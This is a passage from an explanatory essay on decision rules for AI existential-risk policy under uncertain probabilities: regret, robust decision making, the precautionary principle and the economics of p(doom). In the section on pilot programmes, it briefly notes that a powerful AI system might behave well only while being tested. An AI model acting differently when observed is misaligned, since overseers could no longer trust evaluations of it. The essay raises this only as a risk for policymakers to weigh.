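| Probability of catastrophe | Loss without safeguard | Loss with safeguard | Regret without safeguard | Regret with safeguard |
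|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 10.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 250 | 135 | 115 | 0 |

The worst case is 135 units with the safeguard and 250 without it. The largest regret is 9.5 with the safeguard and 115 without it. Adopting the safeguard is therefore the better choice under both rules.

The rules disagree if the range is 0.1% to 3%. The worst case is 25 units with the safeguard and 30 without, which still favours adopting it. But the largest regret is 9.5 with the safeguard and 5 without, which favours doing nothing.

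If the government judges these options by the worst case, it uses only the top of the range, so one expert's very high estimate can decide the choice. If it instead minimises the largest regret, it uses both ends. With two options like these, that gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range as a point estimate, so the government acts as if it had a single probability even though it has avoided stating one. The midpoint is 12.55% for the wide range, which is above the 2% threshold, and 1.55% for the narrow range, which is below it.

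Adding an option can also change the regrets of the existing ones, even if the government wouldn't choose it. Suppose that with the narrow range the government could also buy a stricter safeguard that costs 18 units and removes the risk completely. The largest regret is then 12 for doing nothing, 9.5 for the original safeguard and 17 for the stricter one. The government would switch from doing nothing to the original safeguard only because of an option it would reject. The government also has to judge connected policies together, as Elga's bets showed.

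### A safeguard that can backfire

So far the safeguard has always reduced the risk. Real measures may not, as with a ban that collapses and leaves overseers less prepared. Suppose the safeguard halves the probability of catastrophe if it works but raises it by half if it backfires, and let b be the chance of backfiring. On average the safeguard multiplies the risk by 0.5 + b, so it is worth its cost only if:

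p × (0.5 − b) > 1%

If the safeguard has no chance of backfiring, the threshold for p is 2%, as before. It rises to 4% if b is 25% and to 10% if b is 40%. If b is 50% or more, the safeguard isn't worth buying however likely the catastrophe is.

Over the range from 0.1% to 25%, the possibility of backfiring changes the choice under both the worst-case and regret rules from adopting the safeguard to doing nothing. At a 25% risk, a safeguard that backfires leads to an expected loss of 385 units, compared with 250 for doing nothing. Its largest regret is 135, compared with 115 for doing nothing. If backfiring raised the risk by only a fifth, the safeguard's largest regret would fall to 60, and someone minimising regret would adopt it. Someone judging by the worst case would still reject it, because its expected loss could reach 310 units, compared with 250 for doing nothing.

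Neither the worst case nor the largest regret depends on how likely the safeguard is to backfire. If the risk is 20% and the safeguard has a 1% chance of raising it by half, adopting the safeguard saves 88 units on average, yet a government applying either rule over the full range would reject it. The government could avoid this by leaving such an unlikely failure off its list of possibilities, but that requires a rough judgement of the failure's probability.

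### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making around the turn of the millennium. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, presents it as a way to make better decisions, not better predictions. Instead of agreeing on probabilities and then calculating the best policy, analysts start with some proposed policies and look for the conditions in which each would fail. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* sets out four steps:

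1. The people involved agree on their goals, the policies available, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them.
2. A computer runs the model many times to see how each policy performs in many possible futures.
3. Analysts search the results for clusters of futures in which a policy does badly.
4. Decision-makers compare the trade-offs, or go back to the first step with improved policies, until they settle on one that is robust.

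*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes an early example from climate policy, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. Their model simulated many people and firms whose technology choices affected one another's later choices. Some inputs were well known, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide in the air, but for others they had only a range. There were far too many combinations of input values to test, so they used a search algorithm to select 1,611 representative ones, and then varied only the five most important inputs.

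Robalino and Lempert measured each policy's regret in every future. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences differed and if new technologies either became cheaper at scale or spread as users learned about them. They also calculated how likely severe climate damage and these effects would have to be for the combined policy to be better. Finally, they searched the full set of combinations for counterexamples.

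Under the same approach, officials considering the safeguard would ask "Is p × (0.5 − b) more than 1%?" instead of "What is P(doom)?" Two officials who estimate p at 5% and 20% can both support the safeguard if they think it has no more than a 25% chance of backfiring. They would also have reason to look for a better policy. For example, the government could spend 3 units on a pilot programme that reveals whether the safeguard works, then pay the other 10 units only if it does.

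| Future | Regret from doing nothing | Regret from adopting now | Regret from a pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% risk, safeguard works | 0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% risk, safeguard works | 115 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.1% risk, safeguard backfires | 0 | 10.5 | 3 |
| 25% risk, safeguard backfires | 0 | 135 | 3 |

The pilot is never the best choice in these four futures, but its largest regret is 12.5, compared with 115 and 135 for the other two options. Policies that adapt to new evidence often do well in this kind of analysis.

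The example assumes that the pilot gives a clear answer and that no catastrophe happens while it runs. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. A powerful system might behave well only during the pilot, and a society slowly becoming fragile may look healthy until it collapses. Robust decision making also requires a model of how policies affect outcomes, and this model, like any other, can leave out routes to catastrophe.

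### Good enough in most futures

Analysts who use robust decision making often recommend robust satisficing. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) explain in *What Makes A Good Decision?* that someone following this rule first decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad note that philosophers had paid this rule remarkably little attention, and they discuss two challenges to it.

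One is that a measure of robustness looks like a probability under another name. Suppose the safeguard always halves the risk, and call an option good enough if its regret is at most 5 units. Doing nothing is then good enough when p is 3% or less, and the safeguard is good enough when p is 1% or more. The share of futures in which each succeeds depends on how the analyst spaces the futures between 0.1% and 25%:

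| Spacing of the futures | Doing nothing is good enough | Safeguard is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps, such as 1%, 2%, 3% | 12% | 96% |
| Equal ratios, such as 1%, 2%, 4% | 62% | 58% |

The safeguard is much more robust when the futures are spaced in equal steps, but doing nothing is slightly more robust when they are spaced in equal ratios. Counting futures gives them weights, even if nobody calls the weights probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad take this concern seriously but suggest it may be answerable.

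The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for "good enough" instead of aiming for the best result that is also robust. Mogensen and Thorstad compare robust satisficing to approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. In this comparison, possible futures take the place of voters, and a policy gets a mark from each future in which it does well enough. If approval voting is a sensible way to combine different people's preferences, a similar method might be a sensible way to combine a policy's results across different futures.

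Like approval voting, robust satisficing ignores how badly an option fails. A voter who finds a candidate mildly disappointing and one who finds the same candidate disastrous both withhold approval, and their ballots count equally. Similarly, in the equal-ratio case, robust satisficing favours doing nothing, which fails by up to 115 units, over a safeguard whose regret never exceeds 9.5. For a risk like extinction, a government would need a separate limit on how badly a policy may fail.

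As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a full analysis of AI existential risk using either robust decision making or robust satisficing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that climate and disaster planners widely use robust decision making, but that its suitability for the most advanced AI "remains largely untested". Pilditch wants AI safety policy to draw on methods for deep uncertainty. An online proposal, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in nearly all of them. It suggests starting with a shared software model for AI policy groups.

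RAND has run a related exercise with people instead of simulations. Rich Girven reports that his team held 52 two-hour sessions in which officials, researchers and business leaders responded to one of nine imagined crises involving human-level AI. The team wanted to help people prepare for such crises, not to predict them. Such sessions can reveal missing plans, but 52 sessions on nine scenarios cannot replace testing a policy across thousands of simulated futures.

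### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk.

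Narayanan and Kapoor argue, partly on grounds of legitimacy, that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on openly releasing AI models, for example, would burden people who benefit from those models. A policy with ordinary benefits avoids this problem because people can support it without agreeing about the risk of extinction.

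Suppose such a policy costs 10 units, brings 12 units of everyday benefits, such as better protection against hackers, and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. It is worth adopting at any probability of catastrophe. But at a risk of 25%, this policy is worth only 27 units, while the original safeguard is worth 115. At that level of risk, a government that could afford both should adopt both. A government that accepted only policies worth adopting even at negligible risk would reject the safeguard and forgo most of the available protection.

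The requirement makes the lowest estimate decisive, much as judging by the worst case does for the highest. A commenter on the essay agreed that policies should fit a range of estimates, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. The commenter added that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

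This objection shows that doing nothing is not automatically the safe default, though it does not show that governments should restrict AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can still defend a presumption against restrictions on grounds of freedom, but their claim that restrictions would backfire needs separate evidence.

Another commenter pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which P(doom) doesn't show. If people were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the overall risk of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. Analysts can calculate the asteroid risk if nobody acts and use it as a baseline, but AI has no such baseline because people create the technology, and companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of business.

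A government can compare the probability of catastrophe under different policies without describing a world in which nobody tries to make AI safe, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that the probabilistic approach is useless for AI.

### High stakes and a low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped found research centres on existential risk and AI at Cambridge, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He calls this principle "big bang, low bar". His paper of that name responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI already poses other risks.

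A safeguard that costs 10 units and halves the probability p of losing L units is worth adopting if p is above 20/L. That threshold is 2% for a loss of 1,000 units and 0.002% for a loss of a million.

Price also argues that the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Hospitals admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly dismissing a warning about extinction would be so harmful that, in Price's view, the people who want to dismiss it have far more to prove.

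Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. A one in 10 million chance of extinction is equivalent to 800 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A rate per flight has no obvious counterpart for AI, and one in 10 million per year, per new model and per century are very different standards. But all the expert medians reported earlier are far above one in 10 million, so the choice of standard would hardly affect whether AI risk deserves attention.

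The formula faces the Pascal's mugging objection because 20/L approaches zero as L grows. Price calls the objection reasonable in general and says any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but that depends on disputed estimates.

High stakes also justify attention more than they justify any particular policy. If the safeguard can backfire, it is worth adopting only when p × L × (0.5 − b) is more than 10. As L grows, the 10-unit cost matters less, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether b is below 0.5. A larger possible disaster is therefore a stronger reason to find out whether a safeguard works, but it isn't evidence that it does. Price's principle most clearly supports research and monitoring, which cost little compared with the possible loss and are less likely than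 a ban to make matters worse.

### Precaution and many small steps

Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should not choose a policy that is likely enough to lead to very serious harm. The principle seems to support a ban on dangerous AI without requiring an exact probability. Vredenburgh argues that its implications depend on how many decisions one considers together.

Suppose the principle forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that developers plan 100 releases of slightly more powerful AI, each with a 0.1% chance. A regulator who considers one release at a time will permit all of them, especially as each brings economic or medical benefits. But the chance of catastrophe from the whole series is 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), so a regulator who considers the series will forbid it. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna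 Thoma, notes that the threshold is likely to be vague, so even close to it, one more release never seems to cross it.

No policy is right at every scale, because a regulator who considers a single release should make the opposite decision from one who considers the whole series. Vredenburgh expects culture and politics to determine which scale people use. Given how politicians have handled climate change, she doubts that they will look far enough ahead to ban powerful AI.

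Cappelen and colleagues agree with her about the politics and add that a European ban would do little if the United States and China continued. But they argue that an ideal regulator would impose a ban at some point, for two reasons. The first is that this year's AI development makes next year's more likely, because society comes to depend on the technology. The regulator should include that effect in the risk of each step. In the example, suppose that allowing the first release makes it 10 percentage points more likely that the other 99 will follow. Those 99 carry a combined risk of about 9.4%, so the first release adds about 0.9% indirectly as well as 0.1% directly, which puts its total just above the 1% limit.

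The second reason is that the accumulated risk must eventually reach a trigger point, even if people find it hard to tell when. With these figures, the eleventh release takes the total past 1%. This argument works if each system keeps adding to the danger after its release, for instance by making institutions more fragile. It works less well if each release carries a separate, one-time risk. People who have survived ten releases no longer face the risk from those ten, and the eleventh adds only 0.1%, as the first did.

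A regulator could avoid relying on the trigger by setting a limit for the whole series in advance. If the total risk over 100 releases had to stay below 1%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.01%. The regulator would still have to decide how long the series is, and would need estimates much more precise than anyone can now make. The precautionary principle also can't settle the choice if a ban carries its own serious risk, since it would then rule out both banning AI and allowing it.

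### How much risk to accept for faster growth

The rules so far weigh the cost of safety against a catastrophe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner instead ask how much risk would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows at 1.75% a year with no existential risk from AI. With a takeover, either everyone dies at once or AI serves humanity perfectly and the economy grows at 30% a year.

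Let W₀ be the total value of the future without the takeover and Wₐ its value if the takeover goes well. Extinction has a value of zero. The planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × Wₐ = W₀, so the highest acceptable P(doom) is:

p = 1 − W₀ / Wₐ

Both values use a 3% annual discount rate for future well-being and depend on relative risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people become richer. At 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 1.5, each doubling adds about 71% as much as the one before, so well-being cannot rise above a fixed ceiling.

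| Relative risk aversion | Highest P(doom) the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion of 1.5, which fits most studies of individual behaviour, so their main figure for the acceptable risk is 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the table and the summary give 0.28%.) The growth rate matters much less than risk aversion. At their preferred value, raising growth under AI from 5% to 40% a year increases the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

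When extinction is certain but delayed, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts AI only if humanity has at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, the planner never accepts AI. Even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. The 87.5% figure measures the value of eliminating the risk entirely, but not how much extra spending would reduce it.

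The 0.28% figure also depends on how far today's consumption is above bare subsistence, where the model sets well-being to zero. The published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. People with risk aversion of 1.5 would then have 99.5% of the greatest possible well-being, so even explosive growth could add almost nothing to it. If consumption today were 50 times subsistence instead, the same formula would give an acceptable P(doom) of 8.8%.

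Other assumptions also affect the answer. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might save lives by curing diseases or preventing other catastrophes, which would make the gamble more attractive, though it might also make other dangers worse. They warn that people's attitude to uneven consumption over time may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The model also doesn't let the planner delay AI. In the main case, giving up the AI boom permanently loses only 0.28% of the value of the future, so a planner who expected AI to arrive eventually would accept a ten-year delay if it reduced the risk by even 0.3 percentage points.

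The superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and the worried participants' 25% don't describe quite the same event as the model. But all three exceed 0.28%, the highest risk a planner with risk aversion of 1.5 would accept, so that planner would reject the gamble under any of them. A planner with risk aversion of 1 would accept it under any of them, because the limit is then 45%. The choice of forecast would matter if the limit were 8.8%, because the planner would then accept the gamble at 3% and reject it at 25%.
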